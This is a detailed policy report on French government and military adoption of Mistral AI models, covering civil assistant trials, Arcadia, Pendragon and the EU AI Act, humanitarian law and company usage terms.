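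The contract between DINUM and Mistral is not public. A related public document, the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion*, signed on 13 November 2025, let DINUM spend up to €129,849.19 of the ministry's money on the trial. DINUM agreed to provide by the end of the year a chat assistant running on Mistral Medium 3 or a later version. Tests of Mistral's proprietary models in various state products would continue until June 2026, and the results would guide purchases from mid-2026.

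The model ran on dedicated machines at Outscale with the SecNumCloud label. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants this label to cloud services that meet strict security rules, including protection from non-European laws such as the US CLOUD Act.

DITP's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) evaluated the trial, which ran from December 2025 to June 2026 with 10,000 licences. DITP is the state's directorate for public service reform. It surveyed testers in the finance and justice ministries:

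| Statement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The assistant is useful for my job | 75% |
| It saves me time | 66% |
| I would recommend it to a colleague | 65% |
| Other generative AI tools meet my needs better | 57% |
| I use tools such as ChatGPT less at work because of it | 56% |

These respondents were not typical civil servants, since 86 per cent of the sample belonged to the top grade and only a fifth of the testers were new to generative AI. At the finance ministry, 1,359 testers answered the first questionnaire but only 465 answered the last, and those who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply.

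DITP also ran a small experiment with 33 volunteers. One group wrote an email without the assistant and then summarised a six-page document with it, while the other did the reverse. Using the assistant saved 2.5 of the 21 minutes otherwise needed for the email and 5.4 of the 33 needed for the summary. Two independent markers, scoring out of 20, gave the assisted work about one point more. The gains are modest, and with so few people, differences between the two groups could explain some of them. The timings also exclude later checking by someone else. One manager told the evaluators that the tool saved no time overall, because "I have to validate everything".

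### The university trial

Universities tested the same family of models separately. In April 2025 the higher education ministry asked Amue, an agency that provides shared software to universities, to prepare a sovereign generative AI service. Amue's *MISTRAL ESR* (2026) reports that 72 institutions had signed up by February 2026 and reserved 95 per cent of the capacity. The institutions could connect their own software to Mistral Medium 3.1, which ran in a regional data centre in Rennes, and were due to get Le Chat at the end of March.

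Amue divided the capacity into 540 shares of 150,000 tokens a day each. The median institution took five shares. If a question, a page of context and the answer together use 2,000 tokens, five shares allow 375 exchanges a day for a whole university. That is enough to test a student chatbot or a purchasing assistant, but far too little for everyday use by all staff. Amue acknowledged the limit and wanted the trial to show how much computing power a full service would need. It planned an interim review for early summer, but no results seem to be public.

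The universities' plan for what comes next is clearer than anything the armed forces have published. Amue intended to hold a Europe-wide tender for a framework agreement, under which each institution would sign its own subsequent contracts. It had not decided whether to choose one supplier or several, and Mistral could lose the tender even though it helped to define the work.

### The decision of June 2026

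On 16 June 2026 the government extended the assistant, now called L'Assistant, to about one million state employees, according to Boursorama's *l'État généralise le recours à un assistant IA pour les agents* (2026). The launch was part of a plan called "Notre IA" (Our AI), according to Clubic's *L'État dévoile comment il compte utiliser l'IA pour simplifier tous vos courriers* (2026). France has 2.6 million state employees, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*, so the first rollout reached well under half of them, although ministers spoke of all state employees.

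Modern Ghana puts the cost of installing the assistant at around €700,000, or 70 cents per employee. The finance ministry alone set aside up to €96 for each of its 1,359 testers who answered the first questionnaire, so the €700,000 can hardly include the computing power to answer a million people's questions for long.

To protect sensitive data, the state also barred its employees from using services such as ChatGPT (Imperatrice, 2026, *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*). The legal form of the ban is unclear. DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026) names L'Assistant, Transcripts and the video-call program Visio as the tools to use first, but it has no regulatory force of its own. The ban presumably rests on each ministry's instructions to its staff.

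David Amiel, the minister for public action and accounts, had explained most of his reasons to the parliamentary inquiry on 20 May. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026), he said that staff were secretly using free public tools because they worked well, and that the state would fail from the outset if it did not offer good sovereign alternatives. He did not want AI to add to France's dependence on American software. In his June interview with Imperatrice, he also cited Anthropic's recent cut-off of foreign users. Sébastien Lecornu, the prime minister, similarly cited independence from foreign powers and protection of the state's data that day, according to Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026).

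DINUM still uses American models that it can run itself, despite the Anthropic case. Transcripts, a tool the government recommends in place of foreign services, runs on DINUM's own copy of Whisper, a speech model from OpenAI.

Amiel told the deputies that, to prevent employees from secretly using other tools, the state's own had to perform as well as the ones they used in private life. L'Assistant had not reached that level when the government launched it, judging by the 57 per cent of testers who found other tools better suited to their needs. Carbon (2026) made the same complaint in his headline, *L’État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents*. The government also decided on the general rollout before the evaluation was finished. Amiel announced in May that it would take place that year, and DITP was still collecting answers in June.

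In a written question to the Assemblée nationale, a deputy also objected that the government had not disclosed where it would host the assistant and that Mistral's main investors were not European. Amiel named Outscale as the host in testimony under oath, which answers the first objection. The second is much weaker since the September 2026 funding round, which left most of Mistral's capital under European ownership.

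### The civil and military courses compared

| | Civil administration | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds | DINUM built Albert API and provides L'Assistant | The SGA and AMIAD built GenIAl |
| Whose models | Mistral's in L'Assistant, mostly American and Chinese ones on Albert | Mistral's under the agreement; GenIAl's base model is undisclosed |
| Hosting | Outscale's cloud | The ministry's own machines for GenIAl and secret data; otherwise unpublished |
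| Data | Unclassified, though some is personal or confidential | Ranges from office work to classified information |
| Contract | Trial until June 2026; later terms unpublished | Three-year framework agreement |
| Public documents | Source code, model list, a spending limit and an evaluation | The term, some of the entitled bodies and AMIAD's role |
| Changing supplier | Fairly easy | Probably slower, because of fine-tuning and security approval |

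The difference in data explains many of the other differences between the civil and military approaches. A 2019 decree excludes classified systems from DINUM's remit, as Schaer told deputies who asked about the finance ministry's contacts with Palantir, the American data company. DINUM could not have run the forces' secret models, even if the government had wanted a single service. It can also put its models in a commercial data centre, which the armed forces ministry cannot do with secret files. The separation is harder to justify for unclassified office work, since a budget memo in the SGA is much like one elsewhere in government.

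Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of military documents, since knowing what share of users find a chat program useful would not help anyone attack a network. The civil administration is not fully open either, as it has not published DINUM's contract with Mistral or the terms on which it kept using the company's models after June.

DINUM can change models easily because Albert follows the format of OpenAI's API, as DINUM explains to developers. Many programs use this format, so a developer can often switch models by changing one name in the code. When DINUM moved from an earlier version of Mistral Medium to version 3.5, it kept the old name working so existing programs did not have to change, though they still need testing with each new model.

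L'Assistant would be harder to move to another supplier, mainly for political reasons. The government has presented it as French, and replacing Mistral's model with an American one would be embarrassing even if the data never left Outscale. But Mistral has published the weights of Medium 3.5, so DINUM could probably keep running that version if it had a dispute with Mistral. DINUM did not have this protection when the trial began, because the model used then was closed.

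The two administrations also understand sovereignty differently. Schaer told the inquiry that in practice DINUM looks for immunity from foreign law and the ability to replace any component, partly to avoid depending on a single supplier. This approach favours several interchangeable models, whatever their origin, as long as the state controls where they run. Rondepierre's emphasis on in-house skills at AMIAD leaves more room for a long partnership with one company.

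### Building and buying on both sides

The civil administration and the armed forces each built a platform, adapted a model from elsewhere, and then turned to Mistral for something better. Neither trained a large general-purpose model from scratch, so it is only about half true that the civil state built its AI and the armed forces bought theirs. The finance ministry's arrangement with DINUM and the notification of the military contract were only 33 days apart.

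Both have also continued to build their own AI tools. DINUM still develops Albert API, and it gives civil servants L'Assistant rather than Le Chat, the Mistral product that Marcangeli's announcement envisaged. The state thus buys the model but controls the program that employees use. AMIAD designs its own models for sound and radar, and GenIAl was still running after the award to Mistral.

DINUM and the armed forces ministry differ mainly in how much they have tied to Mistral. DINUM based its most visible tool on Mistral's model but kept a range of others on Albert. The ministry signed a three-year agreement that most of its services can use, and nobody outside knows which alternatives it maintains. If AMIAD keeps several open-weight models ready on its own machines, the two positions are more similar than they appear.

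Government policy now favours buying over building. In a February 2026 circular, the prime minister told ministries to share existing tools first, buy sovereign products second and build only as a last resort. A ministry could still propose a project like Albert, but it would have to show that no existing product met its needs. IGAS (2026) reports that DINUM has counted more than 140 AI products across the state, with between zero and 74 projects per ministry, so the state has plenty of duplication to reduce.

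Amiel also wants the state to negotiate large partnerships as a single buyer to get better prices and service. He plans to turn DINUM into a stronger authority, called Ariane, to handle these negotiations. So far, however, DINUM, the universities and the armed forces have each made their own arrangements with Mistral. The customs service also has a separate assistant for searching the new customs code, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les douanes lancent un assistant IA avec Mistral et Outscale*. There is no public sign that these buyers compare prices.

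## What the armed forces used the models for in 2026

In October 2026, Thierry interviewed AMIAD's Alain Droniou for the technology site Numerama and listed three uses of the ministry's partnership with Mistral: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a combat unit of robots. Reports from June also mention Berthier, the Army's language model for staff officers, and Arcadia, a command system that Mistral is helping to develop.

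No public order or official statement places any of these uses under the framework agreement, and no measured results seem to be public. The ministry could also have obtained the work in other ways. Its engineers can download Mistral's open-weight models for free, the March 2025 protocol already covered joint research, and an arms manufacturer can hire Mistral as a subcontractor. Since June 2026, the ministry has also had a faster way to buy AI for systems that use or suppress force. *Intelligence artificielle* (Ministère des Armées, 2026) puts such AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. The ministry therefore has less need of the Mistral agreement to pay for projects that are closer to combat.

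| Use | Mistral's reported part | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arms contracts | Drafting | Unclear whether a trial or routine |
| Naval missions | Planning | Unclear whether a trial or routine |
| Berthier | None reported | Army staff officers use it |
| Arcadia | One of four named companies | Tested in exercises; in service in late 2027 at the earliest |
| Kill web | None reported | In development |
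| Pendragon | Running the unit | In development; due in 2027 |

### Arms contracts

The Ministère des Armées already provided staff with GenIAl for everyday work, so a separate tool for arms contracts is worth having only if it is specialised in defence procurement. A buyer usually selects suitable standard clauses, then adds technical requirements, delivery dates and penalties. A language model can suggest clauses, turn an engineer's notes into contract wording, or flag a date in an annex that contradicts the main text. A lawyer still has to read the result, because one wrong clause can cost the state far more than the tool saves.

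The tool's main user is probably the DGA. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) describes the DGA's review of its contract clauses as sweeping. Retrieval is a better method than fine-tuning for this tool, because a model fine-tuned on past contracts would tend to repeat the clauses that the DGA wants to replace.

Of all the reported uses, this one looks most like an order under the framework agreement. The agreement is open to the ministry's directorates, and the job needs a general language model connected to existing documents and has too little to do with force to qualify for the faster route. The ministry has not confirmed this or published any results, although it could easily collect data such as the days needed to draft a contract or the number of corrections its lawyers make.

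### Naval missions

A staff plans a naval mission by working back from an objective and a date to the route, fuel, resupply, port calls and maintenance. Much of the information it needs is in text, such as sailing directions and repair reports. A language model can collect this information and draft the plan, but conventional software is better for calculating routes and fuel. "Planning" can refer to anything from a port visit to a combat patrol, so the damage a mistake could do varies widely.

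Cols bleus (2025), a French Navy publication, gives an example of why the forces want to connect their data. A single reading from a piece of equipment may show that a part is wearing out, be an early sign of a cyberattack, or help a headquarters understand an operation. For all three uses, the reading has to reach maintenance staff, cyber specialists and operational planners, which takes storage, computing power and network connections.

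A ship at sea has limited satellite capacity and may switch off its transmitters to avoid detection. A planning tool must therefore run on the ship's own computers or be used ashore before departure. There is no public account of which Mistral models the Navy uses or where they run. The Navy could have ordered licences and engineers' time under the framework agreement, but it could equally have used an open-weight model that AMIAD installed.

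### Berthier

The Army has its own language model, named after Marshal Berthier, according to *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026). Berthier was Napoleon's chief of staff and turned the emperor's intentions into written orders. General Patrick Justel, the Army's deputy chief of staff, described the model to journalists on 4 June. According to *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*, a reprint of the article by the Argentine defence university UNDEF, the model summarises information, finds operational data and helps officers draft proposed courses of action, while commanders make the decisions.

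A course of action is one possible way to carry out a mission, such as crossing a river at a bridge or going round it to the north. A staff normally prepares several and compares them before the commander chooses. The Army's set method for this, MEDOT, starts from the effect the commander wants to achieve.

Officers can check Berthier's summaries and search results against their sources. Its suggested courses of action are harder to check, because an officer under pressure may not notice that a good option is missing. The commander still decides, but chooses among options that the model helped to shape. Staff could reduce the model's influence by sketching their own options before reading Berthier's.

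Berthier's base model is not public. "Its own" most likely means that the Army adapted an existing open-weight model, as AMIAD apparently did for GenIAl. Asgard has made training a model from scratch more feasible, but that would be a strange use of scarce computing time when good free models exist. Mistral's are obvious candidates because they handle French well and the ministry already works with the company. But Justel presented Berthier as the Army's work, and none of his reported remarks connect it to Mistral or the framework agreement.

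Nobody has published an evaluation of Berthier. The Army could test it during an exercise, with a small experiment like the civil administration's. Two staffs would prepare orders for the same mission, one with Berthier and one without, and experienced officers would mark the results without knowing which staff had used it.

### What a command system does

French doctrine defines command as a responsibility that the forces entrust to a member of the military, who has the authority to understand a situation, plan, give orders, direct their execution and judge the results. Control is the part of command that consists of directing and judging. Thales' *L'IA pour les centres de commandements & contrôle* (2026) quotes this definition and describes the systems that support command and control, which are connected to weapons and to sensors such as cameras, radars and weather stations.

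In an invented example, a drone films three armoured vehicles near a village, a radar detects movement on the same road, and a patrol sends a text message about "tanks heading east". The command system first converts the reports to the same format and coordinates. It then works out whether they describe the same three vehicles or several groups, a step called data fusion. If it wrongly treats them as separate groups, the headquarters may prepare for an enemy three times the real size. The system puts the result on a map, with the time and source of each report, and shares it with the units that need it. Once the commander has chosen a response, the system transmits the orders and tracks what happens.

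Older systems handle fixed-format messages well but free text badly, so a language model helps most with free text. It can extract the place, time and direction from the patrol's message. It also lets an officer ask in ordinary French which bridges will carry the brigade's tanks.

Arcadia is the French forces' attempt to build such a system with modern AI. Justel named Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus among the companies developing it. Safran.AI, formerly called Preligens, makes software that recognises objects in images, especially from satellites. Thales builds radars, radios and command software, and Airbus makes military aircraft and satellites. Justel did not say what each company contributes, but Mistral probably provides the language models.

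The Army, the defence staff and the ministry's digital commissariat are also working on Arcadia, a project that builds on the ministry's Artemis platform. The Army has developed some of Arcadia's uses without industry. Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) calls Arcadia a digital ecosystem, and one general has described it as a combination of several programmes. It is safer to think of it as a family of connected tools than as a single product that Mistral or anyone else will deliver.

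### Servers in the field

Justel said that Arcadia would be "highly decentralized". The command posts will connect to servers deployed in the field, which form a mesh network, instead of relying on a distant central cloud. In a mesh, each point has direct links to several others. If four command posts are all linked to one another and one link fails, the two posts it connected can still exchange messages through either of the other two posts. A post that loses all its links still has its own server and its latest copy of the data.

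According to UNDEF, Justel said the system is designed this way because the remaining parts can keep working if others are destroyed or lose their connection, and because it is easier to set up. The Army already has a network of data hubs and is buying more.

The design also has drawbacks. Two posts that lose contact with each other may both assign the same supply convoy, and the software has to detect the conflict when the link returns. Keeping more copies of the data in the field also gives an enemy more to capture, so the servers need strong encryption and a quick way to erase them.

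Field servers also limit the choice of model. Even the compressed version of Mistral Large 4 is far too big for a small server in a vehicle. A model with 8 billion parameters would fit easily but make more mistakes. Arcadia may well use small models at the front and larger ones further back, though nobody has published which models the exercises used.

### An open architecture

In an open architecture, the buyer controls the rules for exchanging data between components, so it can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. Justel contrasted this with a practice the forces had known for years, in which one manufacturer received the whole system, closed it to others and owned the data. "We want an open system where any manufacturer can plug in," he said.

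This helped Mistral, a young company, enter a field that large arms manufacturers have long dominated, but it also makes Mistral easier to replace. If Arcadia connects to language models through a common format, as Albert does, the forces could replace Mistral's model with another once they had tested and approved it.

The competition for the main contracts was still open in October 2026. La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026) reports that Thales built a contender in five months and plans to bid for every layer of Arcadia. Its rivals include Systematic, a Danish maker of command software, and ChapsVision, a French data-analysis company. A company that helped with the early versions is therefore not guaranteed a place in the final system. Mistral has one advantage because the forces could order its models through the framework agreement without waiting for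 the larger contracts.

### Exercises and a date for service

The Army tried Arcadia in Dacian Fall, an exercise in Romania in October and November 2025, and in Orion 26, a large exercise in France in the first half of 2026. Dacian Fall took place before Mistral's framework agreement took effect, so if the company contributed to that version of Arcadia, it did so under another arrangement, such as the March protocol or a separate contract.

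Arcadia's next test was to be the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX), which NATO held in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026. Justel, and later Euronews (2026), announced that France would take Arcadia there. At CWIX, engineers from different countries connect their systems and check whether one can receive and use information from another. The exercise is a good test of whether Arcadia can work with allied systems, but not of whether a headquarters using it makes better or faster decisions.

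No scores from the three exercises appear to be public. Useful ones would include the share of messages that arrived intact, the time from a sighting to its appearance on the map, and the number of false or duplicate targets. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the system worked reliably in field conditions or only in demonstrations for visitors.

The forces presented Arcadia to the press on 29 September. *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines* (Lausson, 2026) reports that it will not enter service before the end of 2027. By then, less than a year of Mistral's three-year agreement will remain. Arcadia will therefore need either a later contract for its language models or models that the forces can keep using without one.

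### Money from Paris and Brussels

La Lettre describes Arcadia as a multi-billion-euro programme, but the ministry plans to spend only about €2 billion on all its AI and data work by 2030. Arcadia must either run well beyond 2030 or draw on other budgets, such as those for command posts and radios.

In April 2026, Parliament debated the updated military programming law. *Amendement N° 731 (Rect)* (Cormier-Bouligeon, 2026) would have set aside €500 million for command AI between 2026 and 2030, a quarter of the €2 billion, but the deputies rejected it. Aurélien Saintoul proposed making freedom from Maven and Palantir a priority of the law, and also proposed sovereign data-processing software. Both proposals received unfavourable opinions in committee, according to a list from the Assemblée nationale. These votes and opinions do not show opposition to Arcadia itself, and in June the minister,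 Catherine Vautrin, told the Sénat that her ministry fully supported it.

France also wanted the European Commission to recognise Arcadia as a European Defence Project of Common Interest, a label for projects that serve several countries. The Commission had set aside €3.3 million in grants but decided that Arcadia did not meet the criteria, according to TNW's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. The details come from internal German government notes that Politico published on 3 September. La Lettre reported the failure in October. The €3.3 million is less than 0.2 per cent of even a €2 billion programme. Missing out on the label may hurt more, because France wants to offer Arcadia to its European partners. France can apply again when the project is more mature.

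The German notes object that Arcadia's data and technology come only from French companies. That description fits three of the four companies well, but Airbus's defence division has its headquarters near Munich. German officials feared replacing dependence on an American supplier with dependence on a French one. They did not want Arcadia to undermine Germany's own data platform, but accepted that the two would have to share information.

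France and Germany had sounded closer two months earlier. TNW's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* describes a summer declaration that named Arcadia and "comparable German solutions" as a starting point, which left each government free to continue with its own system.

### The dispute over Maven

Maven Smart System is the American software that France intends Arcadia to replace. Palantir developed it from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for applying AI to military data. It combines information from many sources to help commanders identify targets and make decisions. NATO chose it for its whole command structure in March 2025, and NATO staff began training on it that August.

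Justel made four arguments against adopting Maven in France, beginning with sovereignty. He asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for another solution. A French parliamentary report had expressed a similar concern more strongly. According to Theatrum Belli's *Les dépendances militaires de la France vis-à-vis de l'étranger*, the report warned that Maven would push out European alternatives once it was in place, and that a decision to take military action might one day pass through an American filter.

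The argument applies to the software, which Palantir controls, and to the company's continued support. Arcadia would give France much more control over both, though probably not over the processors in its servers.

Justel also criticised Maven's ability to exchange usable information with other systems. NATO has common standards for this, called Federated Mission Networking (FMN). He said that Arcadia followed them by design, while Maven had not integrated them. Palantir replied that Maven was "compliant with the principles of FMN" and that the company was working with NATO towards official certification. The company had already shown compliance with two data-security standards that it called building blocks of FMN.

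These statements are less contradictory than they look. Palantir partly concedes the point in its reply, since following a standard's principles is not the same as being certified. But Justel claimed only that Arcadia was designed to comply, which is not certification either.

Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who leads NATO's Maven team, said that Maven already worked with more than ten NATO systems and would soon be fully operational. This is useful evidence of interoperability, but separate connections are a poor substitute for a common standard. If each of NATO's 32 members had one system and connected it separately to every other, the alliance would need 32 × 31 ÷ 2 = 496 connections. With a common standard, the 32 systems would only need to follow the same rules. Martin O'Donnell, a spokesman for NATO's military headquarters, also said that Maven allowed interoperability and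 that nations were free to choose their own systems.

Justel's third argument was that Maven is more centralised and therefore less resilient. His fourth was that NATO has a different version from the US forces, with other databases and functions and "certainly not the same performance". Ruitenberg reports no reply from Palantir or NATO to either claim, and both are hard to check from outside. NATO staff can already use Maven, which is a large advantage over Arcadia even if their version is weaker.

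That advantage largely explains the European position. Justel said partners had told him they adopted Maven because they had no choice and would take a European alternative if one existed. A senior NATO commander told Politico that no real European alternative existed. Britain is working on a similar system, but Colonel Frédéric Vola of the Army staff said it still lacked some technical components.

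Intelligence services have found it easier to leave Palantir. In June 2026 France's domestic service, the DGSI, announced it would replace Palantir's software with ArgonOS from ChapsVision, six months after renewing Palantir's contract. Germany's BfV also chose ChapsVision. These decisions make a European replacement for Maven more plausible, but analysing intelligence files in an office is much less demanding than keeping a battlefield picture up to date while the enemy jams the radios.

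The French forces may need Arcadia to work alongside Maven. A French division under NATO command will need to exchange data with headquarters that use Maven, whatever software the division itself uses. Palantir said it would welcome the chance to integrate with Arcadia.

### The planned kill web

A kill chain is the sequence from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. Traditionally, each sensor sends its information through its own headquarters to a particular group of weapons. A kill web connects all the sensors and weapons, so any suitable weapon can use information from any sensor. With 20 sensors and ten weapons there are 200 possible pairs, and losing one sensor or weapon leaves most of them available.

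Ruitenberg (2026), in *France prepares Ukraine-inspired 'kill web' for battlefield awareness*, reports that the French Army wants to build a kill web as quickly as possible. General Olivier Coquet, who heads the Army's technical section, said work had already started. The kill web will begin with Atlas, the artillery command system that Thales supplies, and later expand to moving or newly discovered targets. Coquet compared it to Delta, the Ukrainian system that connects drones, satellites, artillery and headquarters. The Army had already explored the idea in Scorpion, its programme of digitally connected armoured vehicles.

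The kill web will be part of Arcadia, but Mistral's models will not necessarily help to aim guns. The urgent messages contain coordinates, times and target types, which ordinary software processes in a fraction of a second. A language model could read a patrol's written report before it enters the system, but might copy a coordinate wrongly. Coquet's reported comments do not mention Mistral, and there is no evidence that the framework agreement covers the kill web.

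He said the aim was to fire and make decisions faster, but he gave no target time. A published result would need to include the time from detection to firing before and after the change, and the number of wrong targets, since it is easy to fire faster by checking less. How much of the process a machine may carry out alone is a separate question of law and doctrine.

### Pendragon

AMIAD and the Army began Pendragon in 2025. Its aim is a command system for an all-drone unit, according to Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire*, which summarises a report by GICAT, the trade association for land defence companies. Theatrum Belli's *Guerre des drones* gives 2027 as the target date for the robotic combat unit.

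Thierry's summary uses the verb *piloter* for what Mistral's AI would do with Pendragon. In French this can mean driving a vehicle, but also directing a unit or managing a project. A large language model is usually too slow to steer a robot across rough ground, which takes many corrections a second. It is better suited to turning a commander's order, such as "watch both exits from the village", into separate tasks for each robot, and to summarising what they report. Faster software on each robot would do the steering. Mistral's research with AMIAD on robotics and embedded models could in time reduce the need for this division of work.

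Much of the remaining technology has little to do with language. GICAT's report covers drones that can navigate without satellite signals, locate enemy transmitters and recognise targets in video. Companies already offer many of these functions, and the main difficulty now is making them work together. This is also the main difficulty for Pendragon, because a unit of robots is of little use if a soldier has to supervise each one separately.

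Pendragon could have come from the March 2025 protocol, which included robotics, rather than from the framework agreement. No test results are public, including how many robots one operator can control or how long the robots keep working under jamming.

In July 2026 a Sénat committee concluded that France was not ready for a war of robots and called for robots to become the backbone of its forces. On 26 October General Jacques de Montgros, who had become head of the Army in July, said that the Army had to speed up its adoption of AI and autonomous systems (Noude, 2026, *France : le chef de l'armée de Terre veut accélérer l'intégration de l'IA*).

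## Limits on military use: law, doctrine and company policy

Several sets of rules limit what the French forces may do with a Mistral model, but each leaves large gaps. European AI law mostly exempts military systems. The law of armed conflict binds the people who use a model but has few rules on software that only gives advice. French doctrine rules out one narrow class of weapon, and Mistral's published conditions mostly do not apply when a customer runs the models itself.

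### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company makes them. If AMIAD tunes a model on secret sonar recordings and runs it only for the Navy, that system is exempt from the Act, including its requirements for risk management, record-keeping and human oversight of high-risk systems.

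The word "exclusively" makes other cases harder to judge, because Mistral sells the same general models to car makers and armies. According to the Act's recitals (its introductory explanations), a system sold for both civil and military purposes must comply with the Act, but the armed forces may still use it for military purposes. Developers of general models must also document them, summarise their training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models.

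Further duties apply to a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must test it for serious dangers, protect its weights and report serious incidents. Mistral trained Large 4 on about 7,600 processors for roughly two months. That would pass the threshold if each processor averaged 250 trillion operations a second, which a current data-centre chip can easily do, so Large 4 is very probably covered. These duties concern the general model, and the Act does not require anyone to test whether Large 4's summaries of patrol reports leave out civilians.

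Some of the ministry's own work may fall under the Act. If the SGA used a model to rank applicants for civilian jobs, it is debatable whether that would count as a defence purpose. The Act treats this use as high-risk for other employers. The CEA's civil laboratories can hardly claim the defence exemption. A tool built for the forces would also come under the Act if the Gendarmerie later used it for ordinary policing.

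The ministry includes the DGSE, the foreign intelligence service, but no public source shows whether the DGSE may use the framework agreement. Surveillance falls under separate rules. Under a 2015 law, the prime minister authorises intelligence techniques such as phone tapping inside France, after an independent commission gives its opinion. The law was written mainly to control how the services collect data, but a language model increases what they can do with data they already have, because it can process millions of messages, far more than staff could read.

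### The law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law applies whatever tools an army uses. Its duties fall on states and people, so a headquarters cannot transfer them to a model or its maker. Attackers may target only combatants and military objectives (distinction). They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). They must also do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians (precaution).

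Suppose an officer asks a model to summarise forty reports about a warehouse, and the summary omits one report's mention of families sheltering there. The officer will then judge proportionality without that information. The officer still has a duty to verify, and if there was time to open the reports, a court could well find that checking them was feasible.

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which has bound France since 2001, requires the state to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. An AI office assistant needs no such review, but a model that picks out targets may well need one. Lawyers disagree about software that only advises. A sensible test is whether the software's output feeds into decisions to attack.

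The review also has to be updated when the software changes. If the forces replaced the language model in an open system such as Arcadia, the earlier review would lose much of its value, because the new model would make different mistakes. The ministry has not disclosed a legal review of any system that contains a Mistral model.

### What French doctrine rejects and allows

France opposes fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it calls SALA. In April 2019 Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, promised that the Terminator would not march in the 14 July parade. The ministry's Defence Ethics Committee detailed France's position in a 2021 opinion. *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026), a report for the Sénat's defence committee, defines such a weapon as one that could identify, select and engage a target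 with no human supervision and no chain of command above it. It could also change its behaviour or aims beyond its original programming. France considers such weapons incompatible with humanitarian law because nobody could guarantee distinction, proportionality or precaution.

The definition is so narrow that France gives up little by rejecting these weapons. Few commanders would want a weapon that operated outside anyone's command and set its own objectives.

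The more important category is SALIA, lethal weapon systems with some autonomy. These remain under human command. A person sets the objectives, the rules of engagement, and the limits in space and time, and the machine may then carry out some tasks by itself. The operator supervises the system and can stop it ("on the loop"), but no longer approves each use of force ("in the loop").

The senators cite "fire and forget" missiles as proof that such weapons already exist, but they also say that nobody can redirect such a missile after launch. It therefore fits the part of their definition about setting limits in advance, but not the part about being able to interrupt the weapon. This matters for any future system that loses its radio link to jamming. A drone may attack after losing contact if advance limits are enough, but not if someone must be able to stop it.

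In international talks, France argues for "appropriate" human control, which it considers more practical than the usual phrase, "meaningful" human control. "Appropriate" gives commanders more discretion, since very little control may be appropriate against a swarm of incoming drones. In an opinion of 14 January 2025 on the forces' use of AI, the ethics committee expected intense conflicts and mass attacks to require more automation.

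Le Gleut and colleagues went further in July 2026, recommending that France develop ever more autonomous defence systems without adding rules that might put it behind less scrupulous rivals. They would regulate use but place no field of research off limits. They also argue that when robots fight robots, lethal force against people is no longer the issue. That argument holds for a drone shooting down another drone over open sea, but it is much weaker in a village, where the machine still has to recognise the people near its target.

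The report expresses the senators' view, not government policy, and the government does not appear to have changed the doctrine since. No treaty bans fully autonomous weapons as such.

Little of what the forces reportedly do with Mistral's models is close to the forbidden category. AMIAD told the senators it wants autonomous tactical reasoning that updates in real time for Pendragon, but even Pendragon can count as SALIA if a commander sets the limits. The doctrine's practical effect therefore depends on how strict those limits are, which the forces decide case by case.

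AMIAD has a cell called SANGRIA to evaluate algorithms before they go into defence systems. It examines the whole system, including how a person can supervise it or take back control. That is the right approach for a language model, because how much its errors matter depends on what it is connected to. But AMIAD also builds and buys such systems, and it is small for the task, with 202 staff in March 2026.

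### Mistral's terms

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), in force from 28 November 2025, prohibits content related to "weapons development, military and warfare". The ban applies only to products on Mistral's own platform, and the policy expressly exempts open-source models and products on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. On Mistral's platform, the ban would, taken literally, cover much of a defence ministry's work. The policy's only limit on surveillance is a general ban on content that invades other people's privacy.

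Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) oblige customers on its servers to follow the policy. An officer who used Mistral's public chat program to draft a training exercise might therefore break the policy, but could plan a real attack with the same model on a ministry computer without breaching it.

Mistral has since revised the policy. *Mistral AI Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, records a version dated 11 June 2026. The page quotes a ban on creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities, which was not in the November text. The quoted passages do not show whether the revision kept the military clause and the exemption.

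Separate standard terms cover models run on a customer's own machines. Under the version of 25 March 2026, the company may audit a customer once a year, at ten working days' notice, with access to the customer's premises and computers (Mistral AI, 2026). It may also order the destruction of unauthorised copies, and customers must report any leak of the weights immediately. These clauses mainly protect Mistral's property. The terms apply the usage policy only to audio products, for which they also forbid impersonation and disinformation. A military unit could therefore use a model to help choose targets without breaching the standard terms, but could not use an audio product to clone an enemy commander's voice for deception.

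The ministry's agreement may replace any of these terms. The ministry seems unlikely to let a supplier's auditors into a classified computer room at ten days' notice. Mistral declined to tell Trending Topics, an Austrian technology news site, whether its military deals exclude mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

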